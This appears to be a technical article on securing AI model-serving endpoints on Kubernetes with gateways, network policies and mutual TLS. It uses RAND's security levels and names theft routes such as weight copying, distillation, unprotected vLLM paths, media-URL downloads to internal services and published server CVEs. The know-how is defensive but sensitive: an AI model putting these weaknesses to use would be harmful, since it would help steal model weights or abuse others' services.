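# Network segmentation and service-mesh authentication for protecting model serving endpoints

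## How models are served on Kubernetes and how they can be stolen

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and restricts which parts may open connections to which others. Mutual TLS (mTLS) is an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. Companies use the two together to protect servers that only a few other programs need to contact, such as those that run AI models. Customers never need to connect to a model server directly. The server also holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its owner. Weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

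Many companies run their model servers on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that AI data centers increasingly use Kubernetes. It is appealing partly because a program on one machine can call a program on any other without anyone setting up a link between them. A thief who has broken into one of those programs can therefore call the others too.

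### One request, from client to model and back

A hypothetical company sells a chat service built on its own model and runs the whole service in one Kubernetes cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Cluster Architecture*, a cluster consists of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that manages them. Programs run on the nodes inside pods. A pod is a group of one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) that share a network address. The company sorts its pods into three namespaces (named divisions of the cluster) called "edge", "app" and "inference".

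When a customer types a question, their software opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, a pod in "edge" and the only one meant to take traffic from the internet. The gateway checks the customer's key. It may also count the tokens (words or pieces of words) each customer uses and refuse requests over a limit. Guo and Tomlinson list token counting, rate limits and content filters among the functions of an AI gateway. The gateway then calls the chat application in "app", which adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the company's own instructions. The application calls a router in "inference", which passes the request to a model server.

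A model server, commonly vLLM or Triton, is the program that loads the weights and computes answers. This company's weights take up one terabyte, more than the eight accelerators (specialized chips that do the arithmetic) in one of its nodes can hold. The company therefore splits the model over two nodes, with a model-server pod on each. If the split is even, each of the sixteen accelerators holds 62.5 gigabytes of weights. For every token, the accelerators read weights from their memory again, and the two nodes exchange intermediate results by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without passing through the operating system's network code. The answer then travels back through the router, the application and the gateway to the customer.

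The control plane sets up the pods in advance and takes no part in answering requests. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server receives the company's configuration, a database called etcd stores it, and a scheduler assigns each pod to a node. On that node, an agent called the kubelet keeps the pod's containers running. Each pod also runs under a service account, which is its identity within Kubernetes.

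A separate component, the network plugin (or CNI plugin), connects the pods. Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* states that every pod can communicate with every other pod, on the same node or a different one, unless someone deliberately segments the network. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod is non-isolated in both directions by default, so it may open or accept any connection. Namespaces do not change this, so a pod in the "edge" namespace can skip the application and the router and call a model server in the "inference" namespace directly.

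Answering the customer's question required only a few connections inside the cluster: gateway to application, application to router, router to model server, and the traffic between the two model servers. A cluster with 50 pods has 2,450 possible pairs of caller and receiver (50 × 49), and by default all of them are open. One might connect the model server to a test dashboard that nobody has updated in two years. Network policies, the Kubernetes rules that list permitted connections, can close the unneeded pairs if the network plugin enforces them. Some plugins don't, and the cluster then accepts the policy without blocking anything.

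### Where the weights can be read

A company can encrypt its model weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary accelerators compute on unencrypted weights. Between the storage service and the accelerators, the weights pass through several places where an attacker could read or fetch them.

The master copy of the weights sits in an object store, a service that stores and retrieves whole files. The store may encrypt its disks, but it decrypts the file for any caller with a valid credential, so disk encryption does not stop a thief who has the model server's credential. Each model server downloads its share of the weights at start-up and may keep that share on the node's local disk to avoid another long download after a restart. The weights pass from the disk through host memory (the node's RAM) into accelerator memory, where they stay for as long as the server runs. A thief could also look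 for weights on the links between nodes, which carry intermediate results in steady service but carry weights whenever one node loads its copy from another.

A thief with one credential can copy the whole model from the object store, while either node's memory holds only half of it. Reading accelerator memory also usually requires running code on the node, but this doesn't guarantee safety. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability researchers disclosed in January 2024 that let one process read GPU memory left behind by another on the same machine, possibly including weights. Guo and Tomlinson still list poorly cleared accelerator memory as a threat in 2026, mainly where several customers share hardware.

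Confidential computing hardware can reduce the exposure by isolating data while a processor works on it, so that outsiders see only encrypted data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators that can block access even from their host machine, with encrypted links between accelerators and tamper protection for the memory that holds unencrypted data during computation. According to the standard, current products fall short because the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the host's main processor, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

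Attackers can also steal unplanned copies of the weights, such as training checkpoints, backups, or a file that a researcher meant to delete. RAND treats these copies as a separate attack vector and cites the case of Uber, whose attackers found user data in backups outside the production environment. Even the strictest rules around "inference" don't protect a second copy of the weights in another storage bucket.

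### Three ways to take a model

Weight copying is the theft of a model's weights from disk, memory or the network. It is the worst outcome for the owner because it cannot be undone. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It refers to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

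A thief can also copy all or part of a model using its answers, without accessing the model file. In distillation, the thief sends many questions and trains an imitation on the replies. In parameter extraction, the thief computes some of the model's actual weights from the replies. (Guo and Tomlinson use "model extraction" as another name for distillation, while RAND lists model extraction and distillation separately.) Either attack can consist entirely of requests that look like a customer's and arrive by the same route.

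Stolen access is the use of someone else's permission to query the model, for instance with a customer's leaked key or through a chat application that the attacker has taken over. The attacker can use the model but doesn't get a copy of it, so the company can stop the loss by cancelling the key, whereas it can't undo the copying of a model file. Stolen access can also help with the other kinds of theft. For example, someone distilling the model with fifty stolen keys can spread the questions over fifty accounts, and the account owners are billed for them.

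Copying a model's weights also moves far more data than distilling the model from its answers. One terabyte is about as many bytes as 200 million answers of 750 words each. A defense that looks for large transfers might therefore catch the copying but miss the distillation.

### Attackers and security levels

The common terms for how capable an attacker is, and how much defense is needed in response, come from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from the interviews and published cases. They also defined five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five matching security levels, SL1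 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions, which the table condenses.

| Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Typical examples | Level that should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
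| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years of work, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

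The claims in the table are weaker at the highest levels. A system at SL1 to SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most of their standard operations. SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of its attackers' operations.

All of this rests on structured expert opinion. RAND's researchers asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic defenses. They describe the resulting scores, from 1 to 5, as a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed deeply about the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This is fairly good news for network controls,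 which deal mostly with the attacks on which the experts agreed.

Network controls belong to the lower and middle security levels. RAND puts encryption of network traffic by default at SL2, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put network segmentation at level 3 of their scale. RAND also expects two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A service mesh, the set of proxies that usually supplies mutual TLS between pods, could be one of those layers but not all of them.

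Nothing has replaced the framework since 2024, though others have built on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to "algorithmic insights", meaning the know-how behind a model, with 44 vectors and a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5. They rename the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and say their own levels supplement these. Thiergart and colleagues develop the top level into a draft standard, version 0.1, which mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. It isolates the protected network from all outside networks and allows only internal use of the models inside it, so a chat service that answers customers over the internet could not meet it.

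### What a rule about connections can reach

RAND does not sort its 38 vectors by whether a network control can affect them, but the sorting is mostly easy.

| Category of attack | Vectors | What network rules and mutual TLS can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Keep most pods from reaching a vulnerable program |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Make a stolen password useless from a pod that may not connect |
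| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Little, since certificates and mesh software are themselves targets |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Close forgotten entrances, but not protect stray copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Shield a flawed model server from strangers, but not stop theft through permitted queries |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Defeat wiretaps on the links that the encryption covers, but not side channels |
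| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Nothing |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Nothing against the compromised part itself |
| Human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted staff) | 5 | Nothing against the recruitment itself |

The last three rows hold 15 of the 38 vectors. Carrying a disk out of the building requires no network connection. A bribed engineer may use one, but with their own permissions, so a network rule that allows honest engineers to connect also allows the bribed one.

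Network policies offer partial protection at best against supply chain attacks. In late 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package into prerelease builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and the package extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. No network policy would have kept the package out of a build, but a rule restricting egress, meaning traffic that leaves a pod or the cluster, might have stopped it from sending the data out.

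Network controls help most when an attacker has compromised one system and needs to move to another. In the breach of the retailer Target, which RAND recounts, attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to Target's network to reach the systems that stored customer data. Attackers have reason to move through a network to a model server in the same way, because model-serving software has also had serious flaws. RAND gives the example of ShellTorch, an exploit that let attackers run their own code on TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch models. Segmenting the network doesn't fix such a flaw, but it reduces the number of pods from which anyone can reach it.

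For SL3, RAND advises assuming that attackers have unexpected access, either as insiders or through a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. We must therefore assess a network control by which connections it refuses and what an attacker who already controls a permitted party can still do.

A rule that lets only the router connect to the model servers blocks every other pod, including the old test dashboard. But an attacker who has taken over the router can still do whatever the router could, including sending the model any number of questions without a customer key and without the gateway counting them. Whether that attacker can also get the weights depends on what else the model server allows trusted callers to do.

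## The gateway and application layers in front of a model server

A caller who can send questions to a model server may also be able to pause it or replace its weights through the same network port, and several such functions need no password. The developers of model servers therefore advise companies to put other software in front of the server. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes a setup for Triton in which a gateway or proxy handles authorization and encryption, and Triton receives only trusted, validated requests. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* contains similar advice for Intel's model server.

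### What a model server listens on

vLLM runs a web server on which each function has its own path, such as `/v1/chat/completions` for chat. Its operator can set an API key, a secret that callers must send with each request. According to vLLM's *Security*, the project's own guide, the key protects only paths that begin with certain prefixes, and many sensitive functions lie outside them.

| Function | Examples in vLLM | Does the API key protect it? |
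|---|---|---|
| Inference | `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions` | Yes |
| Inference by other paths | `/invocations`, `/classify`, `/score` | No |
| Metrics and status | `/metrics`, `/load`, `/version` | No |
| Loading adapters (off by default) | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Yes |
| Control | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | No |
| Debugging (off by default) | `/collective_rpc`, `/server_info`, `/start_profile` | No |
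| gRPC, a second interface on its own port (off by default) | Inference and control | No |

The path `/invocations` exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and leads to the same inference functions as the protected paths, so anyone who can reach the port can query the model through it without the key. The protected prefixes change between versions. In version 0.20.0, vLLM's key covered only `/v1`, while newer documentation adds `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`. A company that relies on the key has to recheck the list after each upgrade.

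Even where the key works, it doesn't separate customers from administrators. vLLM can load a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behavior, while the server is running. If the company turns this feature on, any program with the key to query the model can also load an adapter. vLLM's developers advise using a proxy or network rules to limit the adapter-loading path to trusted administrators. Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication*, written for a server based on vLLM, describes the key as basic protection, not a comprehensive security solution.

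Triton turns on its HTTP, gRPC and metrics interfaces by default. It can require a separate shared secret for each category of function, so a company can give its router the secret for inference and withhold the one for loading models. Loading models at runtime is off by default. NVIDIA warns that turning it on can let a caller run arbitrary code, since some models include code and Triton doesn't restrict what that code can do.

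No endpoint in vLLM's list gives a caller the weights, though `/update_weights` lets a caller sabotage them. But a thief who can run code on the server can read everything the server can, including the weights on the local disk and the credential for the object store. Triton's model loading can let a caller run code there. vLLM's guide describes `/collective_rpc`, which runs arbitrary methods on the inference engine, as "extremely dangerous". The company should leave both off, and the layers in front should block requests to use them in case someone turns them on.

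### What each layer checks and changes

The gateway in "edge" handles requests from outside. It checks the customer's key and usage limits, and accepts only one path, such as `/chat`, so it refuses requests for `/pause` or `/invocations`. It also refuses requests over a set size. A 750-word question takes up about 5 kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte is ample for text. The gateway removes the customer's key before passing the request on, because an attacker who later took over the application could otherwise collect keys from the traffic. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can issue its own keys so that developers can use a vLLM server without direct access to it.

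The application in "app" is programmed with what a chat request should contain. It can delete known dangerous fields from the customer's request before forwarding it, or it can write a new request and copy in only the customer's text. Writing a new one is safer because fields the application doesn't copy are left out, including any that a future version of vLLM introduces. The application also sets the model name and the maximum length of the answer itself.

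The field `n`, for example, sets how many separate answers the server writes to one question, and vLLM's default ceiling is 16,384. If the gateway counts requests and allows 100 a day, a customer who controls `n` could collect more than 1.6 million answers a day, which would be very useful for distilling the model. vLLM's guide suggests a ceiling of 64 or 128 for public services. A chat service needs only one answer per question, so the application can always set `n` to 1. The gateway could also detect this abuse by counting the tokens in the answers.

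The application should fill in the request fields that protect customers from each other. vLLM reuses its work on prompts that begin the same way, so an attacker who gets a quick first word can infer that another customer has recently sent the same opening. According to the vLLM project, which lists the problem as CVE-2025-46570, researchers could detect this almost perfectly with openings of eight tokens. The remedy is a field called `cache_salt`, a random secret that keeps one customer's saved work separate from another's. The attack reveals prompts rather than weights, but the prompts include the company's own instructions to the model.

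Images and other media need more care because vLLM accepts a web address in place of a file and downloads the file itself. An attacker could supply an internal address, such as that of the cloud provider's metadata service, which may provide credentials to programs on the machine. The model server would then connect to a service that the attacker cannot reach directly. vLLM can restrict downloads to listed domains and refuse redirects. The application can avoid the problem by downloading the image itself, converting it to a standard format and sending only the result.

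The router in "inference" accepts requests from the application, forwards only those for `/v1/chat/completions`, and chooses a model server. It also adds vLLM's API key, so neither the customer nor the application needs to know it. Its list of allowed paths overlaps with the gateway's so that the router can still block `/update_weights` if an attacker takes over the application and is therefore already past the gateway.

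The model server should enforce its own limits. By default, vLLM rejects media downloads over 256 megabytes and audio files over 25 megabytes. NVIDIA advises treating the values in a request as untrusted, even when the caller has permission to send it, and checking them before using them to open files, start programs or make network connections.

Each layer logs only part of the information about a request. The gateway's log identifies the customer but lacks the full prompt that the application builds, and the model server's log shows every request as coming from the router. If the gateway gives each request an identifier and the other layers record it, an investigator can join the entries. Guo and Tomlinson describe logging both queries and answers as a key first step toward detecting distillation. These logs contain private conversations, so they also need protection.

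### Routing components on Kubernetes

One language-model request can need far more work than another, so sending requests to servers in turn works poorly, and companies often use ready-made routing components instead. The Gateway API Inference Extension, a Kubernetes project, adds a program called an endpoint picker. When a request arrives, a proxy queries the picker, which selects a model server based on metrics such as queue length. The proxy then connects to that server.

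KServe manages the model servers themselves. It creates their pods from a company's description of the model it wants to serve, usually with a helper that downloads the weights before the server starts. llm-d is a set of components for running vLLM across many machines, with a picker of the same design. It can split a request between "prefill" pods, which read the prompt, and "decode" pods, which write the answer.

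| Component | Connections it needs |
|---|---|
| Gateway API Inference Extension | Proxy to picker; proxy to model servers; picker to the model servers' metrics; picker to the Kubernetes API server |
| KServe | Its controller to the Kubernetes API server; the API server back to KServe, which checks new configurations; the download helper to the object store |
| llm-d | Those of the Inference Extension; also decode pods to prefill pods, transfers of saved work between them, and messages about that work between model servers and picker |

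The picker needs only metrics from the model servers, but vLLM serves them on the same port as everything else. A rule that lets the picker connect to that port also lets it query the model or call `/pause`. Limiting the picker to metrics requires a rule based on the request path, which a service mesh can enforce.

If the hypothetical company uses its internet-facing gateway as the proxy, pods in "edge" must connect directly to the model servers, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can reach the servers directly too. A second, internal proxy in "inference" avoids this but adds a network hop. The company's router serves as this internal proxy.

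### The gateway as a chokepoint

The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, the data storage zone holds data and models, the access zone connects the center to outside networks, and the management zone configures and monitors the rest. In the company's cluster, "edge" corresponds to the access zone, "inference" to the computing zone, the object store to the data storage zone, and the control plane to the management zone. The chat application doesn't clearly fit any zone, though "app" is closest to the computing zone.

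The AI gateway belongs to the access zone, where it receives requests and passes them to the right servers. Guo and Tomlinson also allow for a gateway inside the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents that run there, and they call the gateway a "critical security chokepoint" wherever it is placed. They list its usual weaknesses as faulty authentication, poor configuration and an incomplete inventory of the interfaces it exposes. In their view, traditional rules about which user may call which function are often inadequate for AI services, because prompts are longer and more general than ordinary requests.

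The draft doesn't explain how to force traffic through the gateway. A gateway can control access to a model server only if callers can't bypass it, and in a Kubernetes cluster with default settings, every pod can connect to the server directly.

### Model servers open to the internet

Many operators have no gateway. The best counts of such servers are for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama accepts only local connections when installed directly, but its standard Docker setup opens the port to other machines. Its interface has no built-in authentication, so anyone who finds an open server can use its models, delete them or add others.

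Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every public IPv4 address on Ollama's default port once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 10,473 open servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day. The gap between daily and yearly counts helps explain why published figures differ so much. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports a count of unique hosts from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which is closer to a yearly total than to a daily one.

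The newest count is lower. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers on November 10, 2026 and found 7,675 running Ollama. Rapid7 used its own method, so the lower count doesn't prove that exposure has fallen since February. Rapid7 also read each server's list of models and found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers (55%). On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as password lists and Amazon cloud settings. Somebody had evidently tried to read those files, but Rapid7 could not tell whether they succeeded.

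Broader counts are less useful here. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 exposed systems across 44 AI products in July 2026, but nearly 114,000 of these ran n8n, a workflow tool, and more than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which prompted for authentication at the HTTP level.

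Xu and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to vLLM, whose default settings and typical uses differ. Companies can still expose vLLM servers by mistake, since on Kubernetes one wrong setting on the service in front of a model server can give it a public address. The Hacker News describes a criminal operation that scanned for Ollama and vLLM servers without authentication, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports that unknown parties were asking servers how many states there are in the United States, which can reveal that a model is present and which one it is.

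Most of these victims probably lose computing time rather than secret weights, because people mainly use Ollama for models that anyone can download. If a company served a private model this way, an open server would also let anyone distill the model without limit, and the company would have no customer account to cancel.

### Harmful requests that pass every check

A request can pass the checks at every layer and still do harm, for example as part of distillation. Only measures that cover many requests together, such as query limits, have much chance of catching distillation.

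An allowed request can also reach a flaw in the model server, and whether the layers help then depends on which function contains the flaw. In August 2025, the security company Wiz published a chain of three flaws in Triton that let a remote attacker without credentials run code on the server, take it over and read the model. The chain relied on Triton's shared-memory functions, which let programs on the same machine exchange data with the server. Ordinary customers never need these functions, so a gateway that passed only inference paths should have stopped an outside attacker at that step. NVIDIA has fixed the flaws.

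A vLLM flaw from the same year, CVE-2025-62164, could be reached through a permitted path. vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes from text, instead of the text itself. A malformed embedding could crash the server and possibly let the sender run code on it, which would give them access to the model's weights. A gateway that checked only the path and the customer's key would have let the request through. An application that wrote its own requests to the model server would have blocked it, because a chat service has no reason to copy the embeddings field from a customer's request.

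Size limits would not have been a reliable substitute. According to vLLM's guide, an embedding can declare its own dimensions, so a message of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory. A gateway that only measures the message on arrival cannot detect this expansion. vLLM now checks the declared size before unpacking the data and by default refuses anything over two gigabytes.

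Video is harder to deal with because some services need it. CVE-2026-22778, a vLLM flaw disclosed in early 2026, let an attacker run code on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. Removing video fields from requests would have protected a text-only chat service. A service that accepts video should decode it in a separate pod that holds neither the model weights nor a credential for them. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder would then control that pod but still have to find a way to the model server.

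Other flaws leak secrets without giving the attacker control. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, which let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, potentially including prompts, API keys and environment variables. The flaw was in the code that loads model files, so a proxy that allowed only chat requests would have blocked the attack. NewMaxx does not list weights among the leaked data, but companies often keep storage credentials in environment variables, and one of these may be enough to download the whole model.

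The gateway can have flaws too, and it must be reachable from the internet. Censys (2026) reports that attackers have exploited CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM that requires no login. Because LiteLLM stores keys for every model service behind it, one successful attack can expose them all. The company's gateway holds no weights, and only the router has vLLM's key. But in a cluster without network policies, an attacker who controls the gateway can still call `/invocations` on the model server directly.

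## Kubernetes network policies

A network policy can stop a compromised gateway from calling the model server by restricting which pods may connect to it. Each policy selects pods within one namespace by their labels (short tags such as `role: router`) and lists the connections those pods may accept (ingress) or open (egress). The rules cover only pods, addresses, ports and protocols, so they can't allow chat requests while blocking calls to `/update_weights` on the same port.

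### The rule for a connection

A pod can accept any connection until a policy selects it for ingress. After that, it can accept only the connections its policies allow. Egress follows the same rule but is controlled separately, so a pod with only ingress rules can still open connections to any destination. When several policies select the same pod, Kubernetes permits every connection that any of them allows, so their order doesn't matter and no policy can block what another permits.

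A connection must satisfy the rules at both ends. When pod s calls pod d on port q:

```
egress_ok  = no policy selects s for egress,
             OR some egress policy on s lists (d, q)
ingress_ok = no policy selects d for ingress,
             OR some ingress policy on d lists (s, q)

the connection succeeds if egress_ok AND ingress_ok
```

According to the Kubernetes documentation, replies to allowed connections are allowed automatically, so a model server can answer the router without permission to open connections. An attacker who controls both pods could send model weights to the router in these replies.

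### A policy set for the example cluster

The company starts by closing everything in "inference":

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in the namespace, including any the company adds later. Because the policy lists no allowed connections, those pods can neither accept nor open any. The "edge" and "app" namespaces each need their own copy.

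The company then reopens the connections it needs. The model servers, which run vLLM on port 8000, accept calls only from the router. (The remaining examples leave out the first two lines, which don't change.)

```yaml
metadata:
  name: model-server
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: router}
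    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
```

Naming the port also closes every other port on the model server, such as the one for vLLM's optional gRPC interface. The router needs rules in both directions:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: router
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: router}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
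        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: app}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: chat}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: model-server}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
```

The label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` holds the namespace's name. The control plane sets it on every namespace, and nobody can change it.

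Pods usually find each other by name through the cluster's DNS service, which the default-deny policy blocks too. One more policy restores it:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: allow-dns
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
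    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

Similar policies in "app" let the chat application accept calls from the gateway and call the router. Policies in "edge" let the gateway accept connections from the internet and call the chat application. The policies so far do not let the model servers connect to the object store or to each other. The servers need both connections, and each raises its own problems.

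Suppose the old test dashboard runs in "app", and a developer once gave it a policy that permits all egress. The table shows three attempts to reach a model server on port 8000.

| Connection | Caller's egress rules | Model server's ingress rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router to model server | Permit it | Permit it | Succeeds |
| Gateway to model server | Permit only the chat application and DNS | Permit only the router | Fails at both ends |
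| Dashboard to model server | Permit everything | Permit only the router | Fails at the model server's end |

The dashboard's egress policy overrides the default denial in "app" because Kubernetes combines the permissions from all policies that apply to a pod. The model server's own rules still block the dashboard's call. In a cluster of 50 pods, 49 could previously connect to the model server's port, and now only the router can. An attacker who has taken over the gateway must therefore take over the application and then the router, or be limited to the requests that those two will forward.

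### One dash too many

The router's ingress rule combines a namespace and a pod label in one entry, meaning "pods labelled `chat` in the namespace `app`". An extra dash splits the entry in two:

```yaml
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: app}
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: chat}
```

This version admits every pod in "app" and any pod labelled `chat` in the policy's own namespace, "inference". The test dashboard can now call the router and send questions to the model without the gateway counting them. The API server accepts both versions, and the chat service works normally with either, so nobody is likely to notice the difference. The Kubernetes documentation recommends `kubectl describe`, which shows how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy.

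Even a correct selector matches any pod with the right label in the right namespace, so the policy's protection depends on who can create pods there. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports a flaw, CVE-2026-2270, that let users with certain permissions in one namespace create a pod in another. Kubernetes fixed it that month.

### How the network plugin enforces a policy

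The API server only stores network policies, and the network plugin on each node enforces them. The plugin reads the policies, looks up the current addresses of the selected pods, and sets up filters in the node's operating system. An attacker inside a pod normally can't remove these filters, but one who controls the node can.

Plugins build the filters in different ways. Some write rules for iptables, a long-established Linux packet filter, while Antrea uses Open vSwitch, a software network switch. Cilium uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, and looks up permitted connections in a table kept there. According to Kubernetes, Kindnet, a simpler plugin, checks the first packet of each connection against the policies and caches the result for the rest.

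Filters of this kind identify a caller by its network address, so they fail if one pod can forge another's. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) explains that Cilium by default lets a pod send packets only from its own address. Version 1.20 can exempt individual pods, such as VPN gateways, but only if an administrator has permitted this for the namespace.

The 2021 Kubernetes blog post *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* names Flannel as a plugin that doesn't support network policies. On a cluster that uses such a plugin, the company would still see all its policies when it listed them, and the gateway could still call the model server.

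Partial support is harder to notice. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* describes several limits of Amazon's plugin:

- It enforces policies only on Linux nodes that run on Amazon's EC2 virtual machines. Windows nodes and Fargate, a service that runs containers without visible machines, get no protection.
- It skips standalone pods, meaning those that someone starts by hand instead of through a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that keeps a set number of copies running.
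- It covers only a pod's main network interface, so a second one, perhaps for RDMA, escapes the policies entirely.

AWS also recommends replacing the nodes when a company switches from another policy plugin, because the old plugin's filters may remain on them.

Even a plugin with full support needs a moment to process a new policy, and a pod that starts before it finishes may run unprotected for a while. Kubernetes offers no way to check when the plugin has finished. Once it has processed the policy, the plugin must isolate each new pod before the pod's first container starts. The company should therefore create the policies well before it starts the model servers.

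### What standard policies can't do

The Kubernetes documentation lists the features that network policies lack as of version 1.36, released in April 2026. The current version is 1.37, and Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026) gives December 16 as the release date for 1.38. Network World's *Kubernetes 1.37 advances workload-aware scheduling and cluster networking* (2026) describes the main networking change in 1.37 as a continued move to nftables, the newer Linux packet filter. This affects how nodes route traffic to services but doesn't extend what policies can express, so the list probably still holds.

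Kubernetes always permits traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, so someone who controls the node can connect to the model server regardless of the network policies. With most network plugins, a pod that uses the node's network address can also connect. The company can reduce this risk by keeping unrelated pods off the accelerator nodes.

A default-deny policy is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry nearly all application traffic. Whether it also blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, depends on the network plugin. ICMP packets can carry data, so a compromised pod might be able to use them to communicate.

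If the company tightens a network policy while a connection is open, the network plugin may or may not cut the connection. A plugin that checks only a connection's first packets, for example, won't apply the new policy to one that is already open. A thief who is already copying model weights might therefore be able to finish. Deleting the pod ends the connection but also destroys evidence in the pod's memory.

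Standard Kubernetes network policies can't log which connections they allow or block, so a compromised gateway could try every address in the cluster without leaving a record in Kubernetes.

Standard Kubernetes network policies can add permissions but can't explicitly deny traffic. If a developer creates a policy in the "inference" namespace that permits all ingress, no other standard policy can reverse it, so the company has to find and delete it.

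**Encryption and identity.** A policy neither encrypts a connection nor checks a certificate. Kubernetes recommends a service mesh for this.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, network policies can't force traffic inside the cluster through a common gateway. The example policies can't redirect connections, but they have much the same effect on model traffic because they allow only the router to call the model. Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside Job* that pods in a cluster with a service mesh can still connect to each other directly, so companies need network policies as well.

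### Policies for the whole cluster

Kubernetes developers have been working on policies that cover every namespace and can deny traffic outright. They began with two resources, AdminNetworkPolicy for mandatory rules and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy for defaults. Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) announced that they had merged the two into ClusterNetworkPolicy, whose `tier` field marks each policy as Admin or Baseline.

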